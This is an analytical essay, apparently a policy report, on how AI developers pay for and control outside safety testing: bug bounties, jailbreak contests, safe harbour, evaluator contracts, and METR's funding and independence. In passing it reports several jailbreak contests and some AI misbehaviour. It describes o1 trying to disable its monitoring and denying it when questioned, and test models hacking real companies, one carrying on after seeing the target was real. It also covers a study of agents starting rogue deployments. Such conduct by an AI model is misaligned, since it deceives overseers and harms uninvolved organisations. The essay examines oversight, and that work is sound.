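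Whether a bounty attracts serious effort depends on what hackers can expect to earn. Suppose a hacker values her time at $50 an hour and thinks a jailbreak will take 40 hours, so the attempt costs her $2,000. With a reward of $25,000, she breaks even if her chance of success is 8%, because 0.08 × $25,000 = $2,000. She needs a 4% chance if the reward is $50,000 and about a 27% chance if it is $7,500.

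A hacker's expected reward is lower if only the first success counts, as it did for the full reward in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 programme. Suppose ten equally fast hackers enter, each with a 20% chance of finding a jailbreak. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, so each has an 8.9% chance of winning, which is just enough to make 40 hours of work worthwhile. With twenty hackers, each one's chance falls to 4.9%, and the expected reward is about $1,240 for $2,000 worth of work.

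When more people enter, someone is more likely to find the flaw, but each entrant has less reason to look. A developer that wants many people to search hard therefore has to raise the reward, pay several winners or pay participants for their time. OpenAI and Anthropic reduce the problem a little. OpenAI may give smaller awards for partial success, and Anthropic gives participants free access to a model for testing.

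Real hackers don't work only for money, and $50 an hour is a high wage in much of the world. Some enjoy the puzzle or want a reputation that will get them a job. But a hacker needs to be able to talk about her work to build a reputation, and the private programmes mostly forbid that.

A bounty gets a developer a lot of testing for little money. In Anthropic's first test of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to get past them, according to MSPoweruser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*. At a hypothetical rate of $50 an hour, their time was worth at least $150,000. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and owed nothing for unsuccessful work. Most of the skilled work in a bounty goes unpaid, which fits poorly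 with the argument that developers should pay critics because testing is skilled work.

Bug bounties and contests don't pay for a careful report that a safeguard held. A hacker who spends 40 hours trying to break one and fails has learned something useful about the model, but has no reason to write it up.

### Contests

A contest has a fixed period and a set of prizes, and usually gives every entrant the same tasks. The organisers can record failed attempts as well as successful ones, so they can report how often attacks worked. Most bounties reveal only the successful attacks, or none at all.

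The best-known example took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, an annual hacker convention in Las Vegas. The AI Village, a group that runs AI events at the convention, and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence let about 2,200 people attack eight language models in 50-minute sessions. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied the models, and players did not know which one they were attacking. The highest scorers won Nvidia graphics processors. The organisers counted more than 17,000 conversations, and in about 15% of them the player got a model to break a rule or commit a specified kind of error.

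Most players at DEF CON had no special training, so the event was a fair test of what curious people can do in under an hour, but not of what a determined expert can do in a month. The models they tested are also long out of date.

Zou and colleagues describe a more demanding contest in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). In the spring of 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions, offered $171,800 in prizes for making AI agents violate their instructions. Participants attacked 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. More than 60,000 of their 1.8 million attempts (roughly 3%) succeeded.

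Even at that seemingly low rate, an attacker can succeed by trying repeatedly. Zou and colleagues found that nearly all the agents broke most of the tested rules within 10 to 100 attempts, and that larger or more capable models were not reliably harder to break. A single bounty report could not have supported either finding, because both required comparing many models and counting their failures.

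Anthropic's own tests show how much a result can depend on the version tested and the people attacking it. In the first test, 183 people spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. In February 2025 Anthropic put a revised version online for a week and invited the public to attack it. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total. The comparison isn't clean, because the first version also refused many harmless requests, which made it harder to break and less useful as a product. Still, the first result didn't prove the method secure, since the next version was broken within weeks.

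### What few reports can mean

A bounty may bring in few reports because the model has few flaws, but also because the reward was too small, the developer admitted too few hackers, or the flaws were out of scope.

Suppose again that 20 of 100 models have a serious flaw. Ten hackers examine one of the models, each with a 5% chance of finding a flaw if it has one. If their efforts are independent, together they have a 40% chance of finding it. If they report nothing, the chance that the model is flawed falls from 20% to 13%. If a hundred hackers reported nothing, it would fall to about 0.1%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, since hackers read the same papers and try many of the same ideas. If the flaw is out of scope, the risk stays at 20% however many hackers take part.

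Anthropic ran into this problem in June 2026, when its jailbreak bounty was mainly about biological threats. On 9 June it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the American government then imposed export controls on them because of a jailbreak that unlocked hacking abilities. A bounty focused on biology could have gone months without a report, and that would have been no evidence about the risk from hacking. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the models returned with a new filter that blocks this technique "in over 99% of cases".

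Anthropic opened a bounty for hacking jailbreaks when it brought Fable 5 back. That was a reasonable response, but a scope written after an incident covers only the kind of problem that prompted it. The 99% figure also applies only to the technique behind that incident and doesn't measure how many other techniques exist.

Readers can't judge a bounty that turns up little without knowing how many people took part, how long they spent, what was out of scope and how many reports the developer rejected. Google paid out $430,000 through its AI bounty, but that figure doesn't show how thoroughly anyone searched. Anthropic's figures for participants and hours are more useful because they give some idea of the effort behind a negative result.

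### Whether bounties buy silence

Critics say developers use bounties to buy silence. When OpenAI launched its security bounty in 2023, TechTarget noted that the program barred researchers from publicly disclosing the flaws they submitted. Such agreements have long frustrated security researchers by denying them credit and letting companies fix flaws without telling the public. Customers may then never learn that they were at risk, and other researchers cannot check whether the fix worked.

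Defenders of secrecy usually reply that it gives the developer time to fix the flaw before attackers can use it. This argument is persuasive for a limited period, and more so for jailbreaks than for many software bugs. Anthropic's severity scale allows for jailbreaks that exploit a basic ability of the model and may take a long time to patch, so publishing instructions for one would help attackers long before it helped anyone else.

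But the need for time to fix a jailbreak justifies only a delay in disclosure, and Anthropic's rule also covers jailbreaks it has already fixed. An old technique might work again with small changes, or might work on another company's model, which is a good reason to withhold the exact prompt. It is a much weaker reason to stop a hacker from saying that she broke the safeguard, how long it took, and what kind of information she got out. Those facts could help readers judge the developer's safety claims and would be of little use to an attacker.

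Secrecy also causes trouble when one flaw affects several companies. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Stanford workshop that it is unclear whom to tell when a flaw in a model also affects all the businesses that have built products on it. Anthropic's security bounty partly addresses this by letting hackers report similar flaws to other organisations. The confidentiality terms of its jailbreak bounty contain no such exception, so a hacker who wants to warn a competitor about a shared weakness would apparently have to ask Anthropic first.

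Joining a bounty is optional. A hacker could instead test the model as an ordinary customer and publish whatever she found, since the developer would not have paid her to keep quiet. Whether she can do this safely depends on the law and the account terms she accepted.

### Safe harbour

Most AI developers' terms of service forbid what red-teamers need to do, such as getting a model to produce dangerous or abusive content. A researcher who breaks the terms may lose the account she needs for her other work. In the United States she might also face a claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, or under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which restricts breaking digital locks on copyrighted material. Companies have used such laws against security researchers. In its copyright dispute with the New York Times, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research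 into its model amounted to hacking.

In March 2024, Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and 22 co-authors proposed that developers voluntarily make two promises, in a paper they also summarised for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research from lawsuits, and a technical safe harbour would protect researchers from losing their accounts. Both would cover research on any flaw in the system, including every kind of output that the terms of service prohibit. In return, researchers would have to obey the law, protect users' privacy and follow established rules for disclosing flaws.

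Criminals might claim to be researchers to get legal protection. Longpre and colleagues answer that the protection would depend on what a person had done, which she might have to justify in court afterwards. Someone who stole data or published a dangerous flaw without warning would lose the protection. Account suspensions are harder to handle, because a developer's automatic systems have to act before anyone knows who the user is. Longpre and colleagues suggest that independent third parties could review researchers in advance, or at least hear appeals from those who think a suspension was unfair.

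Their review of seven companies found that none offered comprehensive protection. OpenAI, Google and Meta had bounties and legal protection for security research, but these covered problems such as account break-ins and left out most safety research. Meta and Anthropic kept "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith, so researchers whose findings might embarrass either company had little assurance of protection. Companies often gave no reasons for suspending an account and had no formal appeals process.

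More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) repeated the finding about the seven companies and noted that most of them had fallen short of what they had promised. They were among the many prominent developers that told the White House in July 2023 that they would encourage outsiders to discover and report problems.

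Adoption since then has been partial. OpenAI went furthest, extending its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the paper. By November 2025, OpenAI promised in its security bounty rules to give safe harbour to research on model problems if it followed company policy, though the bounty did not pay for such problems. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed stress tests and attacks on its models but did not explicitly promise legal protection.

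Anthropic has moved less. In the May 2026 rules for its security bounty, it promises not to take legal action against good-faith research, but it still decides "in our sole determination" who qualifies. The promise does not mention account suspensions. Jailbreaks are outside that programme, so someone who tests them independently cannot safely rely on it. The clearest protection for jailbreak research on Anthropic's models goes to hackers accepted into its jailbreak bounty, who get free access and permission to attack the model but have to sign the non-disclosure agreement and so agree not to publish.

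However it is worded, a developer's promise binds only the company that makes it. OpenAI tells hackers who test its agents' connections to outside services that they must also obey those services' terms. Prosecutors can still bring charges despite the promise. At the Stanford workshop, Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, a group that campaigns on security law, argued that existing legal protections for security testing should expressly cover problems such as bias and harmful output.

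Safe harbour would cost developers far less than a bounty and, unlike a bounty, would let researchers choose their own questions, work without the developer's approval and publish the answers. But they could still test only models that a developer had already released, which millions of people might already be using.

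## Paid assessments under contract

Researchers who want to test a model before its release need the developer's cooperation, and a contract usually sets the terms. The developer supplies the model and offers a fee, and the evaluator accepts limits on what it may examine and publish. Unlike a bounty, a contract pays for the work itself, so an evaluator can spend weeks on tests that find nothing and still cover its costs. But the developer gains influence it lacks in a public bounty, because it chooses the evaluator and can decline to rehire it.

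### Choosing the tester and the test

Suppose a developer is about to release M, the model that supposedly can't help a beginner make a pathogen, and wants a firm to check that claim. The developer first chooses the firm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), which describes how the industry body's members use outside assessors, says few organisations can do this work and the quality of their methods varies, so developers have to select them carefully. It also says assessors should show that they can protect secrets before they receive any. Both requirements are sensible, but they favour firms the developer already knows, and a developer that wanted a lenient firm could cite either to justify its choice.

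A developer that invites researchers to apply still chooses which ones take part. In December 2024, OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models and selected from the applicants. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI told them that their work would not replace its formal testing.

The developer and the firm then agree on the scope. In its November 2025 statement on outside testing, OpenAI describes three forms of assessment. In an independent evaluation, the outside team applies its own methods to an open question. For example, M's evaluator might write a new virology exam. OpenAI arranged several of these evaluations for GPT-5, on subjects including deception, hacking and planning laboratory work. In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. The third form is expert probing, OpenAI's name for the sessions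 in which specialists score the model's help.

OpenAI used a methodology review for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify. Its staff had retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what a criminal might achieve. Few outsiders have the equipment to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to criticise it instead. The review took several weeks and changed the final procedure. OpenAI published the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for rejecting others.

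That record shows where the reviewers and the company disagreed, which is more than most system cards offer. But a review of methods reveals less than an independent test. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that such a review cannot catch errors that emerge only when someone runs the tests. For example, M's reviewers could truthfully approve the design of a virology exam, and the developer's staff could then mark it wrongly.

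By default, OpenAI gives outside evaluators models meant for the public, and it gives deeper access when an evaluation needs it. For GPT-5, the outside testers working on biology and hacking received versions with and without safeguards. Several other organisations could read the model's written reasoning, which may show that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. This is much better access than an ordinary customer gets, but OpenAI decides what an evaluation needs, and an evaluator may not know enough about the company's systems to ask for the right access.

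Evaluators often test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before training has finished, and the developer may change the model afterwards. M's evaluator can therefore vouch only for the copy it tested, unless the developer lets it repeat the important tests on the final version.

### Days or weeks

The developer decides when to hand over the model and when to release it, so it also controls how long outside testers have. Irregular is a security firm that tests models' hacking abilities for several leading developers. Figures for commercial engagements are rare, but Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that the firm typically has about 48 to 72 hours. In that time it runs at least thousands of simulations on the model awaiting release and at least one older model for comparison. Independent evaluations often need 20 business days or more under AEF-1, many times what Irregular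 gets.

Evaluators have complained that they get too little time to test models. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days, and that some testers had less than a week to test its o3 model. OpenAI replied that automation had made its evaluations more efficient and that it balanced speed and thoroughness well. The dispute continued into 2026 with SecureBio's shortened test of GPT-6 Astra.

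OpenAI's reply is fair for tests that a computer can run and score. It is less convincing for open-ended work, in which someone has to read what the model did, notice something odd and design another test. The Frontier Model Forum itself says that assessments designed by outsiders often require substantial time, particularly when they involve new techniques. A firm with three days will tend to reuse its existing tests, which the developer may have seen before.

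### Who approves the report

After testing, the firm sends a draft report to the developer. This review is useful because the developer can correct mistakes about its own systems and remove details that would help an attacker. It is also when the developer can most easily suppress a finding, and how easily depends on the contract.

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts alongside the November 2025 statement. One excerpt lets the evaluator, called the "Supplier", make non-commercial use of its results for research and academic publication. The evaluator must not disclose OpenAI's confidential information without written permission, and must submit the work "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure".

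Another excerpt defines confidential information to include the evaluator's own work product and the terms of the agreement, so an evaluator would apparently also need permission to disclose those terms.

OpenAI says that it reviews reports for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The published clause does not limit the review to those grounds or set a deadline for a reply, although the full contracts may. Under the published wording alone, OpenAI could refuse to approve an accurate report because it was embarrassing, or approve it months after the model's launch.

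Another, less restrictive excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and exempts noncommercial research on publicly available versions of a model. Under that exemption, M's evaluator could repeat its tests on the released model and publish the results without asking permission. But this excerpt refers to a "Researcher" where the first refers to a "Supplier", so it may come from a different kind of agreement and may not cover a paid firm. Tests on the public version also would not replace tests on a helpful-only version.

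Anthropic's terms vary with the evaluator. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic announced three tiers of outside assessment in October 2026. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, conduct narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval. METR was the only evaluator in the top tier, where Anthropic can remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of a model's architecture. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

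CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic introduced the tiers after researchers worried that developers could sway reviews by limiting publication and controlling access. Anthropic gave the best terms to an evaluator that takes no fee. It does pay Accenture, but UA.News does not say which tier Accenture belongs to, and readers of Accenture's reports would need to know.

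A developer with the right to block or redact a report does not always use it. In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, done under older terms, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but altered no conclusions. A month later, Anthropic did redact another METR report, on how fast the company's AI development was speeding up. The redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Readers can take both cases into account because METR disclosed them, but they couldn't do so if a contract required its own terms to be kept secret.

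Evaluators also withhold information on their own initiative. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that every new project starts at the firm's highest level of secrecy and that staff must justify any wider release. A gap in an Apollo report may therefore reflect Apollo's judgement about danger rather than the client's wishes.

### The report and the release

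A developer may write a summary of the assessment for its system card, while the evaluator publishes a longer version elsewhere. The summary probably gets more readers. M's developer could report that the firm "found no critical risk" and leave out that the firm had wanted two more weeks.

OpenAI says that outside assessments help inform its model release decisions, but nothing in its published excerpts lets an evaluator delay a release. The Frontier Model Forum likewise says that outside assessments complement internal safety processes and do not replace them. The gpt-oss review shows that outsiders can change how OpenAI tests a model, but OpenAI gives no example of an outside assessment stopping a launch.

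Contracted evaluators have published unwelcome findings. In December 2024 Apollo reported that OpenAI's o1 model could scheme against its users in artificial test scenarios. The model sometimes tried to disable the software monitoring it and usually denied this when questioned. OpenAI summarised the findings in its system card and released o1 the same day. Apollo had judged that o1 was probably not capable enough as an agent for such behaviour to lead to catastrophe. OpenAI later cited Apollo's report as an example of work it had reviewed before publication.

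The case shows that OpenAI's approval process allows some unfavorable findings to be published. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would approve findings that would cost it money, because this finding did not delay the launch and is the kind of dramatic result that Leicht thinks can suit a developer. A published report also cannot show how often evaluators softened or abandoned other reports. Apollo's fee for this assessment does not seem to be public, though Apollo generally charges for its work.

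### The next contract

A rule like OpenAI's, that payment in cash or credits never depends on the results, is essential because a firm paid more for a favorable report would have an obvious reason to write one.

But an evaluator paid a fixed fee still hopes for more work. Suppose a firm earns $300,000 per assessment, whatever it finds, and believes the developer will rehire it 90% of the time after a mild report and 60% of the time after a harsh one. If the developer rehires it and it writes only mild reports from then on, it can expect ten more jobs, including the one it was rehired for, because 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. A harsh report today lowers its chance of being rehired by 30 percentage points, which reduces its expected income by 0.3 × 10 × $300,000, or $900,000.

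In general, if *F* is the fee, *p* is the chance of another contract after a mild report and *q* is the chance after a harsh one, the expected loss from a harsh report is (*p* − *q*)*F* / (1 − *p*). With these invented numbers, the loss is three times the fee for the current job, even though the contract pays the same for either report. The firm has a reason to soften its report if it believes *p* is higher than *q*, even if the developer makes no threats and doesn't intend to punish critics.

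The gap might be small in practice. A developer that wants a reputation for openness may rehire a harsh critic, and might look bad if it dropped one it had publicly named. A firm also loses less if it can easily replace the client, but most specialist firms would struggle to do so because there are few developers of leading models to sell to.

Apollo Research accepts payment for its assessments and tries to limit the conflict of interest with four rules. It refuses work if the fee depends on the outcome. It does not accept separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Staff with a financial interest in such an organisation may not take part in evaluating it. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research.

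The ban on grants and investments stops a developer from paying a modest fixed fee for an assessment and then giving the same firm a large research grant, which the firm would hesitate to put at risk. Arthur Andersen's consulting fees from Enron worked in much the same way. Apollo's rule leaves the assessment fee as the only payment, and Apollo generally asks for a fair market rate. A fee far above that rate would amount to a gift, and one far below it could make the firm dependent on favours such as free credits.

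Apollo Research charges for evaluations mainly because it wants the field to develop like larger, more established industries, where clients pay for checks. It also believes that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and it treats client payment as an interim arrangement until the field reaches an "ideal state" in which other mechanisms may work better. METR reached the opposite conclusion and refuses fees.

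Apollo gives a good reason to pay evaluators, but doesn't show that the developer under test should be the one paying. Outsiders can't tell whether a fee is fair because there are so few buyers and published prices. The recusal rule covers financial interests, and the published summary doesn't mention friendships or job applications, though Apollo says it has shared only some details of its policy. None of the four rules removes the incentive to please a developer to win the next contract. Apollo could reduce that concern by publishing the share of its income from each developer.

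### What other developers disclose about payment

OpenAI explains its general policy on payment but not what it pays any evaluator. Most of its competitors disclose less.

Anthropic is the most open of the developers about paying for its own evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that, when the company announced its arrangement with Accenture, it acknowledged that it would be paying its own evaluator and that pooled or government funding would be better. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes red-teaming and tests of safeguards. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic also says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

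A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture as a whole plausibly does not depend on Anthropic, because it has tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue. The Faculty staff who do the evaluating may still feel dependent on Anthropic if it is one of their largest clients. "Not dependent" is also a lower standard than full financial independence, which would rule out any fee from Anthropic.

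Google and Meta have confirmed that Irregular tested their models, but did not mention fees in their reported statements about that work. Google, Meta and xAI do not appear to have published general policies on paying evaluators. All three signed the White House accord without saying how they will pay for the outside scrutiny promised in it.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, warns that outside assessment cannot reach the necessary scale without clear economic models, and calls for sustainable funding. But its report gives no fees, no standard contract and no rule about payment that depends on results.

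### Who answers for a contractor's error

In the spring of 2026, models from four developers entered real companies' computer systems during tests run by Irregular. In the tests, a model had to break into a fictional company on a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Some of the test machines had an open internet connection that the developers had not expected. One of the fictional companies shared its name with a real one, and several models attacked the real company instead.

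Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the most serious incident, a model obtained login credentials and reached a database of several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. A larger search in August found a fourth incident, from January, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*.

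The companies assigned blame differently. Anthropic describes a misunderstanding with its partner and says that either of them could have prevented the incidents by checking the connections or watching the logs. It is making repairs "as if the responsibility were ours alone", a generous approach that does not settle who is legally liable. OpenAI attributed its case to Irregular misconfiguring the testing environment, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*.

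Irregular blames a human oversight for the shared name and promises a clearer process for agreeing on each test's setup with customers. It adds that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps, which made them hard to distinguish from the hacking the models were supposed to do. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security firm TrustedSec, was unimpressed. "It's confusing since this is essentially the job they're supposed to be performing," he told The Record, in *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*.

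The short testing window probably made errors harder to catch. A firm that runs thousands of long simulations in two or three days can't read most of them before it reports. Irregular doesn't blame the deadline, and checking the internet connection once would have taken little time. But reading more of the logs would have required more staff or a later deadline.

The developer should answer first to the companies that its model attacked. Those companies had no contract with either party and never agreed to take part. The developer chose the contractor and supplied a model without the safeguards that customers get, which Anthropic says would have blocked the attacks. It also had the records, since Anthropic found the three incidents within two days of starting to look. Irregular should answer to its clients because its test network did not match what they had told their models.

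A developer can confirm that a vendor's test network has no route to the internet without making the test less independent. Supervision threatens independence if the developer starts to choose the questions or edit the conclusions, and this check involves neither. A developer might object that it hires specialists because they know more about building such tests, and that supervising every detail would make the test less independent. But Anthropic seems to accept that such checks are appropriate, as it has promised more rigorous ones on its vendors.

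The legal position is unclear. The Record asked Irregular, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in August whether the affected organisations were considering legal action, or whether law enforcement had been in touch about possible computer misuse offences. None responded to those questions. The contracts may say which party would pay for the damage, but they are not public.

The public also learned about the incidents slowly. Anthropic disclosed its cases on 30 July, and Meta and OpenAI had acknowledged theirs by early August. Google confirmed only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report, that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May. According to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*, Google said it had made sure the companies knew and that the model had stopped in all three cases. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model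 hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had felt the incidents did not require public disclosure.

Irregular could have told the public much sooner. It says it informed the developers concerned in late July, but in August it declined to tell The Record whether any other clients were affected. When it published its account later that month, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers". Google had not yet commented publicly, and a reader would have counted three affected developers when there were four.

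Irregular, a paid contractor, published an account of its own mistake that left out a client that had not yet spoken publicly. It may have had no choice, because under a contract like the one OpenAI published, a client's name and anything learned during its tests could both be confidential. The mistake was not a finding about a model, so the omission doesn't show that Irregular softens its assessments.

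Britain's publicly funded AI Security Institute was more open than Irregular about a similar problem. That August, it reported unsanctioned activity by models in its own tests. According to The Record, it named the models, said how many incidents there were and when it had detected them, and committed to an independent review. Irregular did not say how many incidents there were in total. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said of Irregular's account that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader".

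When four developers use the same firm, one mistake can affect the evidence about all of their models. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that what had looked like four companies losing control of their models was largely a problem with one supplier. That argument is right about the open connection, but it doesn't explain why some models stopped after identifying the target as real and others continued. Clean reports on four models are also weaker evidence when they all come from one firm than when they come from four, because a flaw in the one firm's methods could produce the same wrong answer each time.

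Irregular says it has fixed the known problems and will have staff review more of what models do during tests. In July Anthropic was discussing a separate review by METR, which would have access to all the transcripts.

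## Evaluators that refuse developers' money

An evaluator that charges no fees has no future contracts to lose, but it still depends on the developer to invite it back. METR is the best case for judging how much refusing money achieves, because it has never accepted funding from an AI company and has described in some detail the pressure that remains.

### What METR and AVERI accept

METR relies mainly on donations. The Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED, gave it its first large sum, and its other supporters include foundations, pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. METR also refuses donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The words "at the direction of" extend the rule to money that an employee asks a charitable fund to send in the fund's name. The rule doesn't mention investors or former employees who have kept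 their shares.

METR says it wants independent funding to help keep its research accurate and to pursue the questions it finds most promising. Its best-known finding, according to Business Standard, is that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete on their own doubled about every seven months over six years. Independent funding matters for studies like this because a developer that wants one new model checked before launch has little reason to commission them.

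The large exception is free use of models. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. METR's policy on personal ties is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the relevant report. Readers can then see that a tie exists, but not how much it mattered.

AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, sets different limits on the funding it accepts. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, co-founded the nonprofit think tank after seven years at OpenAI. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he names eight funders, none of them a leading developer, and says that several former and non-executive current employees of such developers have also donated. No donor supplies a majority of the total. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab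 have offered AVERI free credits for their models.

METR would turn away the gifts from current employees. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Brundage, who defends these gifts by saying that the donors "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability. That is plausible, since an employee who pays for scrutiny of her own employer probably wants the scrutiny. But she may also own shares in the company, which would give her a reason to prefer audits that don't hurt it too badly. Because METR bans such gifts, readers don't have to guess at these donors' motives.

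AVERI can argue that it needs less protection because it studies auditing and promotes standards for it, and doesn't intend to conduct audits beyond some pilot projects. I wouldn't rely much on that argument, if only because a lenient standard would help every developer, not just the one being audited. AVERI also has a donor whose interests oppose those of developers, the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI and writes its own standards. Brundage told Kahn that the company gave money because audits can check compliance with those standards.

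### Depending on an invitation

By October 2026 METR's website listed 22 assessments of AI models and companies, 19 of them labelled as partnerships with a company. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese models that anyone can download. The list included no assessment of an American developer done without that developer's cooperation.

An innocent explanation is that cooperation gives METR far more information, so refusing it would be odd. But the list also means that the public has seen very little of what METR writes about an American company that doesn't want it involved.

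Access also restricts what METR's staff can say between reports. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which researchers use even when both speakers know which model they mean. Under its rules as of February 2026, staff should not comment on developers based on non-public information. A researcher may say that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but should avoid saying that no company comes close to some capability unless METR says so officially. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model counts as a slip, because the listener could work out by elimination which models it does have access to.

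These are reasonable rules for people who hold other companies' secrets, and without them METR would see much less. But they mean that the outsiders who know the most about developers are among the least free to talk about them. If a journalist asks a METR researcher which company is the most careless, the researcher will not answer from what they have seen.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In February 2026 METR began a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR wanted to know whether those agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

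Each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI, and access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw written reasoning. METR then wrote a private report for each company and one public report covering all four. The companies decided which of their non-public facts METR could disclose. The public report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), came out on 19 May and concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' defences.

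None of the four had the right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. This was an improvement on METR's earlier arrangements, but a month later OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff again had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

The companies kept two other powers. First, until a company approved the release of any of its information, it could leave the pilot for any reason, and METR would not disclose that it had taken part. Since the private reports came before that approval, a company could apparently read METR's assessment of it and then leave without being named.

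All four named companies stayed to the end, so the exit may never have been used by anyone.

Readers still can't tell whether a fifth company began the pilot and dropped out. The right to leave also gave each participant some unspoken leverage, because METR knew that pushing too hard over one paragraph might lose it a quarter of the study.

Each company could also redact non-public information about itself or have METR present it anonymously. METR noted a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. Some interesting supporting details were therefore removed without notice. Anonymity also casts suspicion on sound companies. If an evaluator reports that one of four companies has a serious weakness without naming the company, a reader can only put the chance at 25% for each, so the weak company avoids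 most of the suspicion.

METR says that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the pilot's design, including the silent exit, as well as smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety, and sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the main assessment.

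METR describes cutting claims that were both shaky and irrelevant, as any careful editor would, but it mentions cutting only unflattering ones. If a draft contains ten weak claims that flatter a company and ten that don't, removing five of the second kind makes the published version more favourable to the company, even if every deletion was defensible. METR may have been just as strict with weak praise, but it doesn't say so.

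Avoiding comparisons probably hurt readers more. A customer choosing between two developers, or a regulator deciding which one to inspect, needs to know how they compare. Comparisons could also lead developers to compete on safety, which is one of the few things that could make a voluntary assessment change a company's behaviour. METR's caution is still understandable, because a company ranked last would have a good reason not to take part next time.

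METR says it stands by its claims and conclusions despite this, and that future assessments need clearer standards for what companies must disclose. One reader was less forgiving, commenting that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That seems right, but it affects some parts of the report more than others. The main conclusion deserves a good deal of trust because it was unwelcome to all four companies and none of them could block it. But readers can infer almost nothing from what the report leaves out. For instance, the lack of a complaint about Google is not evidence that METR had none.

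### Six days at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company brought in METR. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation.

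OpenAI paid no fee but supplied free credits, and the investigators used roughly $400,000 worth. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a whole basic audit costs about that much. The amount is also less than 1% of the $71 million that donors had recently promised METR, so METR could have paid for the model use in this investigation. It is harder to say whether METR could pay for all its model use, because its funding page gives no total.

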